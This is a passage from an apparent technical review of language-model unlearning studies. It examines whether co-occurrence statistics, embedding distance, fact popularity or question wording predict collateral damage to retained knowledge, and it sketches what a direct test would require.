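All these studies observe existing overlap, so something else about the overlapping examples might cause the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed the overlap deliberately in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia and kept biology separate from everything else to a different degree in each.

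To do this, they adapted a training method from Shilov and colleagues. In every layer, they reserved a small group of parameters for biology, including one of the 32 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. On biology articles, training updated only the reserved parameters. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. On the remaining articles, training updated all parameters as usual. They used this method on the six models for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of their training steps.

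The researchers then measured entanglement by averaging each text's final-layer activations and comparing the biology texts with the rest. Their main score divides the spread within the two groups by the distance between them, and two other distance measures gave consistent results. The models fell into two clusters, with a large jump in separation between the 40 and 60 percent models.

They unlearned biology from every model with three methods: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent gives the most weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently, and weight divergence regularisation drives the parameters away from their original values. Both also train on retained text. The table compares the damage in the fully entangled model with the damage in the most separated ones, measured when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Adjacent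 text means medicine, chemistry and the environment, which none of the methods trained on.

| Method | Damage to retained text | Damage to adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | no clear order |

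RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained text as weight divergence regularisation, so its fourfold difference is between very small numbers. Its 20 percent model was also an exception, doing about as well as the most separated models.

This is the best evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But as Wybitul and colleagues point out, their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. An obvious candidate is where knowledge is stored, since the procedure was designed to gather biology into a few parameters. Knowledge stored in one place may be easier to remove even if its representations still overlap with others. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of separation, although they repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds.

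The experiment supports the second premise, but it also shows that co-occurrence counts alone cannot predict how much damage an edit will do. All six models learned from the same articles, so their counts were identical, yet the damage differed by a factor of four because it depends on how the model was trained. Counts might still predict which topics are damaged most within one model, but the experiment did not test this topic by topic.

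### Why the two premises are not enough

Even correlations of 0.7 between co-occurrence and overlap, and between overlap and damage, would not guarantee that co-occurrence predicts damage. If the two known correlations are a and b, the third must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With both at 0.7, the range is 0.49 ± 0.51, or from −0.02 to 1.

Co-occurrence and damage can each have a correlation of 0.7 with overlap without being positively correlated with each other. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables treated as vectors, so a correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. If co-occurrence and damage lie on opposite sides of overlap, they are about 91 degrees apart and their correlation is just below zero. If they lie on the same side, they can coincide. *when is correlation transitive* explains that two equal correlations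 guarantee a positive third only if they exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. For two positive correlations a and b, R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the general condition a² + b² > 1.

In the worst case, co-occurrence could correlate with the overlap between topics, and overlap with the damage from unlearning, while co-occurrence predicts none of the damage. Suppose the overlap between smallpox and other topics is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one from appearing in the same documents and the other from a shared style of writing, such as the format of a research paper. Each part then has a correlation of 0.71 with the total. If the edit disrupts only what the model does with research papers, the damage follows the second part, which is independent of co-occurrence.

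Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence and the linearity of a relation, which is among the highest for a full-sized language model, though linearity is not the same thing as overlap. The best correlation between overlap and damage on TOFU was 0.49. If linearity is used as a stand-in for overlap, these two figures allow the correlation between co-occurrence and damage to be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.90. If co-occurrence affected damage only through overlap, and these statistical relationships were linear, the correlation would be the product of the two figures, 0.40, and co-occurrence would explain 16 percent of the variation in damage.

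Co-occurrence could also predict damage better than either link suggests. Any measured overlap is an imperfect stand-in for whatever the edit disrupts, and the counts may capture something it misses, such as how much text about vaccines the forget set contains. Only a direct test can settle this, by counting the co-occurrences, running the unlearning and comparing the counts with the damage on the same topics.

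## Tests of co-occurrence as a predictor in language models

No published study seems to have tested whether PMI or association norms predict the collateral damage of unlearning in a language model. Three studies come close. One scores questions with a co-occurrence graph, but it measures whether the model retains the targeted facts rather than whether it loses harmless ones. Another changes which facts appear together in the training text, but reports only average losses. The third compares several predictors record by record, but uses an email network instead of co-occurrence counts.

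### A co-occurrence graph of Harry Potter

Shah and Le (2025), in *The Limits of Obliviate*, tried to predict which questions about an unlearned subject a model can still answer. Their framework, SKEB, is inspired by theories of human memory in which activating one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it. They expected well-connected facts to be harder to unlearn because the model could reach them through several linked concepts.

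The graph covers 1,296 characters, places, objects and events from the seven Harry Potter books and links those that appear in the same chapter. It has 35,922 links, so the average entity has about 55. The 2026 revision of the paper added a graph of US senators, which links senators that a text mentions together.

Their main measure gives each question x a score:

score(x) = Σ freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n)

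The sum runs over the entities n that the question names. Freq(n) is how often the question names n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest of a few central entities, presumably including Harry. A question that names Harry and an owl one link away from him, once each, would then score 1 + 0.85 = 1.85.

Shah and Le tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They unlearned each subject with WHP and, separately, with gradient ascent plus a KL penalty. They asked questions in four styles of wording. AI judges estimated what percentage of each answer was factual, which Shah and Le call recall. When they correlated the score with recall, they compared questions only with others in the same style.

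| Stage | Correlation between score and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with KL penalty | −0.25 to −0.14 |

The score explains 15 to 26 percent of the variation in recall before unlearning, but at most 11 percent after WHP and 6 percent after gradient ascent. The first version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.77 for unlearned models, on Harry Potter alone.

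The negative correlation after gradient ascent may not be real. If it is, it suggests that gradient ascent does the most harm to the best-connected knowledge. High-scoring questions had better recall to begin with, so they had more to lose. But if the model had lost everything, the correlation would be about zero rather than negative. Greater harm to well-connected knowledge would fit the argument from co-occurrence, because central characters appear throughout the forget set and gradient ascent acts on them at almost every step.

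However, the sign depends on which questions are compared. Within each style of wording, questions with higher scores had lower recall after gradient ascent, but styles with higher average scores had higher average recall. The same conflict appeared when Shah and Le reworded 100 low-scoring questions to raise their scores and 100 high-scoring ones to lower them. The table gives recall before and after the rewording.

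| Questions | After WHP | After gradient ascent with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, then raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score, then lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

After gradient ascent, recall fell when rewording raised the questions' scores and rose when rewording lowered them, as the negative correlation predicts. But before the rewording, the high-scoring questions had almost three times the recall of the low-scoring ones.

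Rewording a question to raise its score usually also adds cues to the answer, because the score goes up mainly when the question names more people and places. Shah and Le used embedding similarity to check that the meaning stayed the same, but that does not remove the cues. The added cues could explain the better recall after WHP. After gradient ascent, the extra names might instead trigger whatever the model had learned to do with forbidden material, as the word "Challenger" did in Peleg and colleagues' experiment.

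How the judges measured recall adds to the problem. They were instructed to count "objectively verifiable" statements, with no mention of the subject being unlearned, so an answer that merely repeated names from the question in a true sentence could count as recall.

The score also probably does not measure co-occurrence. Its formula uses only the number of links between entities, not the number of chapters they share. Harry appears in nearly every chapter, so if he is a central entity and every shared chapter creates a link, almost everything in the books is one link away from him. The score would then be close to a count of the names in the question. Even for an obscure character three links away, a second mention adds 0.61 to the score, while moving the character one link closer adds only 0.11.

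Shah and Le's own figures support this reading. One of their other measures is the average number of times the question mentions each entity it names. This measure does not use the graph, yet its correlation with the main score is 0.98.

They also trained a classifier to predict which questions an unlearned model would answer factually. Its best AUC on held-out questions was 0.834. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they trained the classifier on Harry Potter and tested it on senators, the AUC fell to 0.69, and the reverse gave 0.65. Three measures that correlate with the main score at 0.97 or more each had an AUC of only about 0.51 when used alone, so the 0.834 can't be credited to the graph. One possible reason for these low AUCs is that the relation has opposite signs after the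 two unlearning methods and cancels when the data are pooled.

Even without these problems, SKEB would not test collateral damage, because its questions are about the subject the model was meant to forget. The only check on harmless knowledge was a general benchmark, on which every unlearned model kept 93 to 95 percent of its original performance. The same graph could be used for a proper test if it included real things that appear in the books. For example, King's Cross station shares chapters with Harry, while Paddington station probably shares few, so co-occurrence would predict that unlearning the books does more harm to knowledge of King's Cross than to knowledge of Paddington.

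### Facts in the same paragraph

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) separated the effect of co-occurrence from that of meaning. They taught models the same facts in different arrangements of text, unlearned some of the facts, and measured what happened to the rest.

One set of facts consists of 862 family and biographical details about 100 invented people. The other comes from TOFU and has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B on these facts in three arrangements:

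- **Separate texts.** Every fact has a short text of its own, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father."
- **Shared paragraph.** One paragraph summarises everything about a person, so his birthplace, job, wife and children run together.
- **Shared paragraph, own sentences.** The facts about a person stay in one paragraph, but each has its own sentence.

Every text came in three paraphrased versions. The forget set for the family facts was 100 of the 862, chosen at random, so for most people in it, the model had to forget some facts and keep others.

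The unlearning texts described each targeted fact by itself, in one or three wordings that the model had not seen. If the researchers had used the training paragraphs as the forget set, they would also have directly unlearned the retained facts in them. Because they used separate texts, any extra damage to retained facts that had shared a paragraph with a targeted fact had to come from how the model had learned them.

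They used two unlearning methods. The first was gradient ascent, for up to 75 steps. The second, task vectors, trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original parameters the opposite way:

θ_unlearned = θ_original − α (θ_overfit − θ_original)

A larger α gives stronger unlearning.

Wu and colleagues measured knowledge as the probability that the model gave to the correct completion of a newly worded sentence or answer. They divided the scores for targeted and retained facts by their starting values and plotted one against the other as the unlearning grew stronger. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the two kinds of fact disappear at the same rate, and approaches 1 if only the targeted facts disappear. The table averages the area over both methods and both numbers of unlearning texts.

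| Model and facts | Separate texts | Shared paragraph | Shared paragraph, own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, family | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, family | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 4B, family | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B, authors | 0.64 | 0.54 | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B, authors | 0.60 | 0.47 | not tested |

Putting targeted and retained facts in the same paragraph reduced the area under the curve by 0.10 to 0.17, leaving it close to 0.5. Unlearning therefore removed the retained facts almost as fast as the targeted ones. If the curve has the form y = xᵖ, its area is 1/(p + 1). In that case, when the targeted facts have lost half their score, the retained facts keep 69 percent of theirs at an area of 0.65 and 54 percent at an area of 0.53.

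Training on the retained facts during unlearning did not remove the effect. With a method that combined gradient ascent on the targeted facts with ordinary training on the retained ones, Llama 2's area for the family facts was 0.64 with separate texts and 0.54 with shared paragraphs. For the author facts, the figures were 0.64 and 0.47.

Giving each fact its own sentence within the same paragraph recovered more than half of the lost area in Llama 2 and Gemma 2, and about a quarter in Qwen3. Document-level co-occurrence is the same whether or not the facts share a sentence, so counting shared documents would miss a difference that counting shared sentences would capture. This is evidence against assuming that a wide window is best for counting co-occurrence.

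Separate sentences may also have helped because, unlike a dense summary, they look much like the sentences that Wu and colleagues used for unlearning and testing. The model may have learned the facts in a form that the unlearning texts could target more precisely. If so, the style of the sentences mattered as well as the distance between facts.

The models also did not start with equal knowledge, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference in area between separate texts and shared paragraphs. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) report that Llama 2 gave the correct completion an average probability of 0.68 after training on separate texts but only 0.46 after training on shared paragraphs. Facts that a model knows less well may be harder to keep apart. However, when each fact had a separate text in only one wording, Llama 2 started at 0.47, almost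 the same as with shared paragraphs, and its area was 0.64, compared with 0.53 for shared paragraphs. Gemma 2 started at 0.39 with single separate texts and 0.40 with shared paragraphs, and its areas were 0.61 and 0.48.

In the same comparison, Wu and colleagues also recorded the score on retained facts when the score on targeted facts had fallen to 0.1. For Llama 2 and the family facts, the retained score was 0.14 to 0.22 with single separate texts and 0.11 to 0.15 with shared paragraphs, down from about 0.47 and 0.46 at the start. Strong unlearning therefore cut the retained score by more than half even without shared paragraphs. Sharing paragraphs lowered it further, but scores this low left little room for a difference.

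Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model forget whole paragraphs by targeting every fact about ten people. No targeted fact then shared a paragraph with a retained one. The areas rose to between 0.53 and 0.60 but were still below those for separate texts in all five rows of the table. This comparison is less controlled because it changes which facts the model has to forget as well as their arrangement.

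The area also depended on how often the training text stated a fact. For Gemma 2, it was 0.61 when every family fact had one wording, 0.68 when only the retained facts had three wordings, and 0.56 when only the targeted facts had three. The changes were smaller for Llama 2 but went in the same directions.

Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that co-occurrence can cause collateral damage, but it does not show that counts can predict which facts unlearning will damage. The arrangement allowed only a few values of co-occurrence, whereas real counts range from zero to millions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, because they fine-tuned their models on facts about invented people. They also report averages over all the retained facts and do not forecast the damage to individual ones.

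Their data could support such a forecast. If the 862 family facts were spread evenly over the 100 people, about a third of the people would have had no fact in the forget set. One could check whether those people's facts survived better than everyone else's retained facts in the model trained on shared paragraphs. The model trained on separate texts would be the control, because the facts about a person in those texts share a subject but not a paragraph.

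### Private records in the Enron emails

The remaining study does compare predictors item by item. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked why unlearning some people's private details also makes a model forget other people's. They extracted pairs of a person and a private detail, such as an email address, from the energy company Enron's emails, which a US regulator had made public. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Enron data and news articles and then unlearned part of the private data.

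Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 14.5 percent of direct questions about the private details. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the records, it correctly answered 0.49 percent of the questions about those records and 0.43 percent of the questions about the rest. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to lose all the private records, so the drop on the other records served their goal, but it would be collateral damage for a developer who wanted to keep them.

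They measured forgetting for each record as

forgetting = log P(detail | original model) − log P(detail | unlearned model)

so a detail whose probability falls to a hundredth of its original value scores 4.6. They then compared forgetting in the records outside the unlearning set with three predictors.

| Predictor | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Position in the email network | −0.05 |
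| Similarity of hidden states (activations), last layer | up to 0.36 |
| Gradient similarity, gradient ascent | 0.73 |
| Gradient similarity, NPO | 0.55 |

The email network, which links people who wrote to each other, did not predict forgetting. The similarity of hidden states had no meaningful correlation with forgetting at the first layer and began to correlate with it only around layer 16 of 28. Gradient similarity, measured here as the dot product between a record's gradient and the average gradient of the unlearned records, explained 53 percent of the variation in forgetting after gradient ascent and 31 percent after NPO. This correlation is expected from the first-order estimate for a step of gradient ascent. Part of it may come from the length of the record's own gradient, which on TOFU predicted damage about as well as overlap did.

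The result for the email network is only weak evidence against co-occurrence as a predictor, because the network is a poor proxy for co-occurrence. The first problem is how the study measures a person's position in the network. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, gives a high score to a node that a random walker following the links would visit often, so it measures how central a person is in the whole network. Personalized PageRank makes the walker keep returning to chosen starting points, so it measures how close a person is to those points. *PrivUn* defines its graph measure as Personalized PageRank but reports the correlation for "an individual's PageRank score".

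If the correlation of −0.05 was computed with ordinary PageRank, it shows only that central people's details were no more likely to be forgotten. An employee who wrote to just three people, all in the forget set, would have a low ordinary PageRank but a high Personalized PageRank. A forecast based on co-occurrence would also put this person at high risk of being forgotten. The distinction matters less if the forget set is a large random sample, because central people then tend to be close to it as well.

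Chen and colleagues offer some evidence about closeness from the ten people outside the forget set who had the strongest connections to it. They describe these people's forgetting scores as surprisingly low. One score was −3.74, which means the unlearned model gave this person's detail about 42 times as much probability as before. Ten examples are not enough to establish a correlation between closeness and forgetting.

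Even a good measure of closeness in this network would differ from co-occurrence in the text. People who email each other do appear together, because the header names both sender and recipient. But the network doesn't link two people who appear together in a contact list or a report and never exchanged an email. The PMI of two people's names across the emails would be a fairer measure. Co-occurrence also depends on which texts the model was trained on. Each evaluation question concerns one person. If the model also learned the private details from texts about one person each, no training text named two correspondents together, so co-occurrence counts from those texts would not link them.

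Private details are also unusual knowledge in that one person's phone number can't be inferred from a colleague's, whereas facts about smallpox and vaccines depend on each other. Chen and colleagues make this distinction and limit their negative finding to private data. For general knowledge, they expect forgetting to spread to facts related by meaning, so that losing facts about France also affects facts about Paris.

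The records do share a format. Every question follows the same template, and the addresses of people at one company end in the same few tokens. Unlearning one address makes those tokens less likely after similar questions, which would make the model worse at recalling the other addresses, regardless of who wrote to whom. The results on TOFU fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues found no natural network among its invented authors, so they treated each author as unconnected. The model originally answered 42 percent of the questions about the authors' birth dates and birthplaces correctly. After gradient ascent on a fifth of these facts, it answered none of the questions about the rest correctly.

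*PrivUn* shows that damage can spread between records without a social connection. It did not count which people or details appear together in the training text, so it doesn't show that co-occurrence fails to predict damage.

### What a direct test would require

Related studies either use a predictor other than co-occurrence or predict a different outcome. Su and colleagues forecast damage from embeddings, while *What Should LLMs Forget* and *GONE* relate it to similarity inside the model. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) describes a method for predicting the side effects of RMU from internal features found only in the original model, only in the edited model, or in both. The method requires the edited model, so it can't help a developer decide whether to run the edit.

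*LMEnt* (2025) uses co-occurrence counts from pretraining data to predict how firmly a model holds a fact. The researchers put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether the model repeated it. The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer seldom appeared together in the training data. It was also somewhat more likely to repeat a false answer that seldom appeared with the subject. The researchers did not change the model's parameters or measure harm to other facts. Still, the result suggests that a retained fact's own co-occurrence count, such as how often "France" appears with "Paris", might affect whether it survives an edit. A good test would include both this count and the fact's co-occurrence with the forget set.

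A direct test needs a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Merullo and colleagues have already searched OLMo's corpus for pairs of subjects and objects. The rest of the design would come from Su and colleagues' grid of 100 forget sets and 100 topics.

The number of topics needed depends on the claim. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

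n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

independent topics. If the true correlation between co-occurrence and damage were 0.40, the value that the earlier chain of estimates suggested, 47 topics would be enough. With 100 topics, a study could detect a correlation of about 0.28.

Showing that co-occurrence adds something to embedding similarity is harder. Suppose that co-occurrence has a correlation of 0.40 with damage, embedding similarity has a correlation of 0.50 with damage, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. The correlation between co-occurrence and damage after accounting for embedding similarity is then

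(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.14

and detecting it would take about 375 topics. Using many forget sets would increase the number of measurements, but they would not all be independent if some topics are fragile under almost any edit. The analysis would need to subtract each topic's average damage across all the forget sets first, and then check whether co-occurrence predicts what remains.

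## Competing predictors: embedding distance, popularity and sentence form

Researchers have tested embedding distance more thoroughly than the other simple predictors that co-occurrence counts would have to beat. They have also found that damage varies with the popularity of the forgotten facts and the wording of the test questions, and either factor could make co-occurrence look predictive when it is not. An even simpler predictor ignores the forget set and assumes that the topics most damaged by earlier edits will be damaged again.

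### Embedding distance

Su and colleagues took their forget sets from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They turned each passage into 384 numbers with a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and clustered similar passages into ten groups. From each group they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They unlearned every set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions, in which the tokens it should forget have lower scores.

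Average damage fell with distance for every combination of model and method. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same cluster and 2.42 times on passages from other clusters. NPO and UNDIAL raised forget-set perplexity much less, to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its original value.

Even so, most of the damage from gradient ascent had little to do with distance. These averages give a damage ratio of 0.81 for the same cluster and 0.54 for the others, so unrelated subjects suffered about two-thirds as much damage as neighbouring text. The difference was smaller on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell by 3.6 points for the same cluster and 2.9 for the others. Neither embedding distance nor co-occurrence can explain damage that is the same for every topic.

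Some clusters caused more widespread damage than others when unlearned, and some were more vulnerable to damage. Su and colleagues report a 2.15-fold difference between the most and least damaging forget sets for gradient ascent on Llama. They also give 2.15 as the ratio of 5.20 to 2.42, so one of the two may be a mistake.

To forecast the damage ratio, the researchers computed 80 features for each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set. Some features describe one set alone, such as the length of its texts, the variety of its vocabulary and the similarity of its passages to each other. Others compare the two sets, such as the ratio of their average word counts. The most important of these comparisons is the distance between the sets' centroids, or average embeddings. They trained three kinds of regression model on these features: ridge regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees.

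They set aside one cluster for a final test and cross-validated on the other nine, training on the forget sets from eight clusters and predicting the damage done by those from the ninth. The table gives R², the share of variation in the damage ratio that the forecasts explained. The third column uses the regression model that did best in cross-validation, the one a developer would have chosen. The last column uses the model that did best on the final test cluster.

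| Model and method | Cross-validation | Final cluster, model chosen beforehand | Final cluster, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The forecasts for UNDIAL kept most of their accuracy on a new subject, while those for gradient ascent lost much of theirs. The final test covers only ten forget sets on one subject, so another subject might have given quite different results.

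The tests also seem to hold out forget sets but not most of the evaluation topics, so a topic in a test pair would usually have appeared in training with other forget sets. If some topics are damaged by almost any edit, the regression could use features such as text length to identify them and predict their damage without any information about the forget set.

In the ridge regression, centroid distance had by far the largest effect, with more damage to closer sets. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the cross-validation on Llama using only the centroid features. This time they reported Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

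| Method | Centroid features only | All 80 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.426 | 0.541 |
| NPO | 0.353 | 0.557 |
| UNDIAL | 0.597 | 0.591 |

The extra features helped with gradient ascent and NPO but not with UNDIAL. However, these figures conflict with the cross-validated Spearman correlations that Su and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, which are 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. The 0.93 could be for Qwen alone, but the UNDIAL range covers both models, so the figure for Llama should be at least 0.86 instead of 0.591. The R² values fit the higher figures better, since an R² of 0.82 implies a Pearson correlation of at least 0.90. Perhaps the lower figures come from ranking the topics within each forget set and the higher ones from pooling all the pairs, but Su and colleagues do not explain the difference.

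The discrepancy affects how much co-occurrence could add to the prediction. A Spearman correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14 percent of the variation in the rankings unexplained, while 0.541 leaves about 71 percent.

It is also unclear whether the clusters and the features come from the same embeddings. Su and colleagues name the embedding model for the clusters but describe the one for the features only as a sentence-transformer, a family that includes all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Using one model for both would make the forecast easier, though not circular, because the damage is a change in the language model's perplexity. The researchers discarded every passage that fitted no cluster, which left subjects that the embeddings separate cleanly. The discarded passages may include some that connect two subjects, such as an account of milkmaids and smallpox, and co-occurrence and embedding distance are most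 likely to disagree on passages like these.

None of the 80 features is a count of co-occurrences in a corpus. The vocabulary features compare how varied the wording is in the two sets, without checking which words they share. The study therefore provides a baseline for co-occurrence statistics but does not test them. Someone with the data could add the PMI between each pair of topics as an 81st feature and see whether the forecasts improve.

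The full forecast also requires fitting the regression to about 90 earlier unlearning runs with the same model and method. A developer without those runs could still rank topics by centroid distance alone.

### Popular facts

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found that facts are harder to remove when they appear more often in training. They trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn questions and answers about either the frequent group or a rare one. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about the targeted people's employers fell below 20 percent for both groups. But when given the start of a biography to continue, the model named the right employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group.

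Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 7B with facts about capitals, book authors and assorted Wikipedia topics. They counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training corpus, then unlearned 100 facts from either the top third or the bottom third. For the same loss of general ability, the model retained the frequent facts better. Even when it stopped stating them, its score on a true-or-false version of the questions stayed above 99 percent.

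The frequency measure that Krishnan and colleagues use is thus a first-order co-occurrence count, but it counts how often the two halves of one fact, such as France and Paris, appear together. Forecasting damage requires a count of how often a forgotten topic appears with a retained one. Krishnan and colleagues measured how well targeted facts survived, so the idea that frequency also protects retained facts is still a guess.

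Unlearning popular targets might also cause more collateral damage. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues tested this in *The Silence of the Facts* (2026) with 11,600 questions about real people, places and works. They measured popularity by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the facts, then unlearned either the most popular tenth or the least popular tenth. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Before unlearning, this overlap was between 0.97 and 1.00 for every group.

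| Facts tested | Gradient ascent, popular | Gradient ascent, rare | NPO, popular | NPO, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted facts | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Retained, same subject | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Retained, same answer | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| All retained facts | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Unlearning popular facts did much more damage than unlearning rare ones, but it also removed the targeted facts much more thoroughly. A rough correction is to divide the loss on all retained facts by the loss on targeted facts. For gradient ascent, this gives 0.72 for popular targets and 0.36 for rare ones, so unlearning popular facts still looks more harmful. For NPO, the figures are 0.27 and 0.26, so the difference almost disappears.

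Gemma 7B showed the reverse pattern. When gradient ascent targeted popular facts, their score fell only from 0.91 to 0.85, and the score on retained facts did not fall. When it targeted rare facts, their score fell from 0.46 to 0.25, and the score on retained facts fell from 0.50 to 0.40. In both models, more forgetting of the target facts came with more damage to retained facts, whether the targets were popular or rare.

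These results also only partly support the claim that popular facts resist removal. Popular facts resisted removal in Gemma under most methods, and in Llama under RMU and a method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained facts. But gradient ascent alone and NPO removed Llama's popular facts more thoroughly than its rare ones. How the model learned the facts may also matter. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.54 on popular facts and 0.05 on rare ones, so it learned most of the rare facts only during fine-tuning.

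Comparisons within a single run avoid the problem of unequal forgetting. After gradient ascent on popular facts, other facts about the same subjects scored 0.32, compared with 0.41 for retained facts in general. NPO produced a similar gap, 0.77 against 0.83. Co-occurrence would predict these gaps, because facts about one subject tend to appear in the same documents, but similarity of meaning would predict them too. There was no consistent gap when the targeted facts were rare.

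Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, also examined the target's place in a hierarchy that runs from broad concepts, such as the DNA double helix, to details, such as the year of its discovery. They found that broad or central items were harder to change and that unlearning mostly did not spread beyond its target. Broad concepts are also likely to be common, so frequency may partly explain why they were harder to change. Their unlearning method taught the model a replacement fact, which may be why its effects spread less than those of gradient ascent.

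### How frequency distorts the counts

Frequency affects raw co-occurrence counts and PMI in different ways. Let f(x) be the number of documents that mention the forgotten topic, f(y) the number that mention a retained topic, and N the total number of documents. The definition of PMI then gives

log O = log f(x) + log f(y) − log N + PMI(x, y)

where O is the number of documents that mention both. For a single forget set, only log f(y) and PMI vary between retained topics, so a ranking by raw counts depends on both.

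PMI still depends on frequency too, because it has a ceiling:

highest possible PMI = log₂ (N / the larger of f(x) and f(y))

If smallpox occurs in 200 of a million documents, its PMI with a topic found in 100 documents can reach 12.3 bits, while its PMI with a topic found in 5,000 can reach only 7.6. This lower maximum for common topics adds to PMI's bias toward rare pairs.

Suppose a rare topic appears in 100 documents, 2 of which mention smallpox, and a common topic appears in 10,000, 20 of which mention it. The raw count ranks the common topic first, while PMI ranks the rare one first, with 6.6 bits against 3.3. Even if association had no effect on damage, raw counts could seem to predict it if common topics were damaged more, and PMI could if rare topics were, perhaps because the model had learned them less well.

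The remedy is to include log f(x) and log f(y) in the regression that predicts damage. For pairs that appear together at least once, log O and PMI then add the same information and receive the same coefficient, so the researcher can use either. If the regression combines several forget sets, the researcher should compare them at the same level of forgetting. Otherwise, a popular target could seem to do more damage simply because the edit removed it more thoroughly.

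### Sentence form

Retained questions may suffer because they resemble the forgotten questions in wording, even when the subjects have nothing to do with each other. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made Llama 3 8B forget ten famous people and compared three groups of retained questions:

- **Same profession.** If the target is J. K. Rowling, these questions concern other writers, such as Mark Twain.
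- **Linked people.** These questions concern people such as the actor Emma Watson, whose Wikipedia page links to the target's page and is linked from it.
- **Similar wording.** If the model has to forget when Rowling was born, a question in this group might be "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

Chang and Lee adjusted four unlearning methods so that each made the model forget the targets to a similar degree. Under all four, performance fell most on the similarly worded questions. It fell about equally for linked people and for people in the same profession.

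Mutual links give a crude measure of co-occurrence by showing that each person's page mentions the other. In this comparison, co-occurrence predicted damage no better than a shared profession and worse than similar wording. The result is not decisive, because people in the same profession often appear together too, and because a link is either present or absent, while co-occurrence counts vary widely. The study also had no differently worded questions about unrelated people, which would show how much damage to expect without any resemblance. Relatedness did seem to matter when the wording was similar, since the greatest losses were on questions that were worded like the forgotten ones and also concerned a linked person or someone in the same profession.

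To measure similarity of wording, Chang and Lee replaced names with placeholders and computed

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one question into the other) / (length of the longer question)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" are two edits apart, and the longer question has 17 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/17, or 0.88. "What is X's date of birth?" means the same as the first question but has a much lower similarity to it.

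However, the real cause may be the kind of fact a question asks for rather than its wording. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the test questions, the group that had been similarly worded still lost more than the others. A paraphrased question about Mandela's birth still asks for a date of birth, so the edit may have damaged the model's ability to recall dates of birth. This would fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that models can use the same matrix for every fact of one relation.

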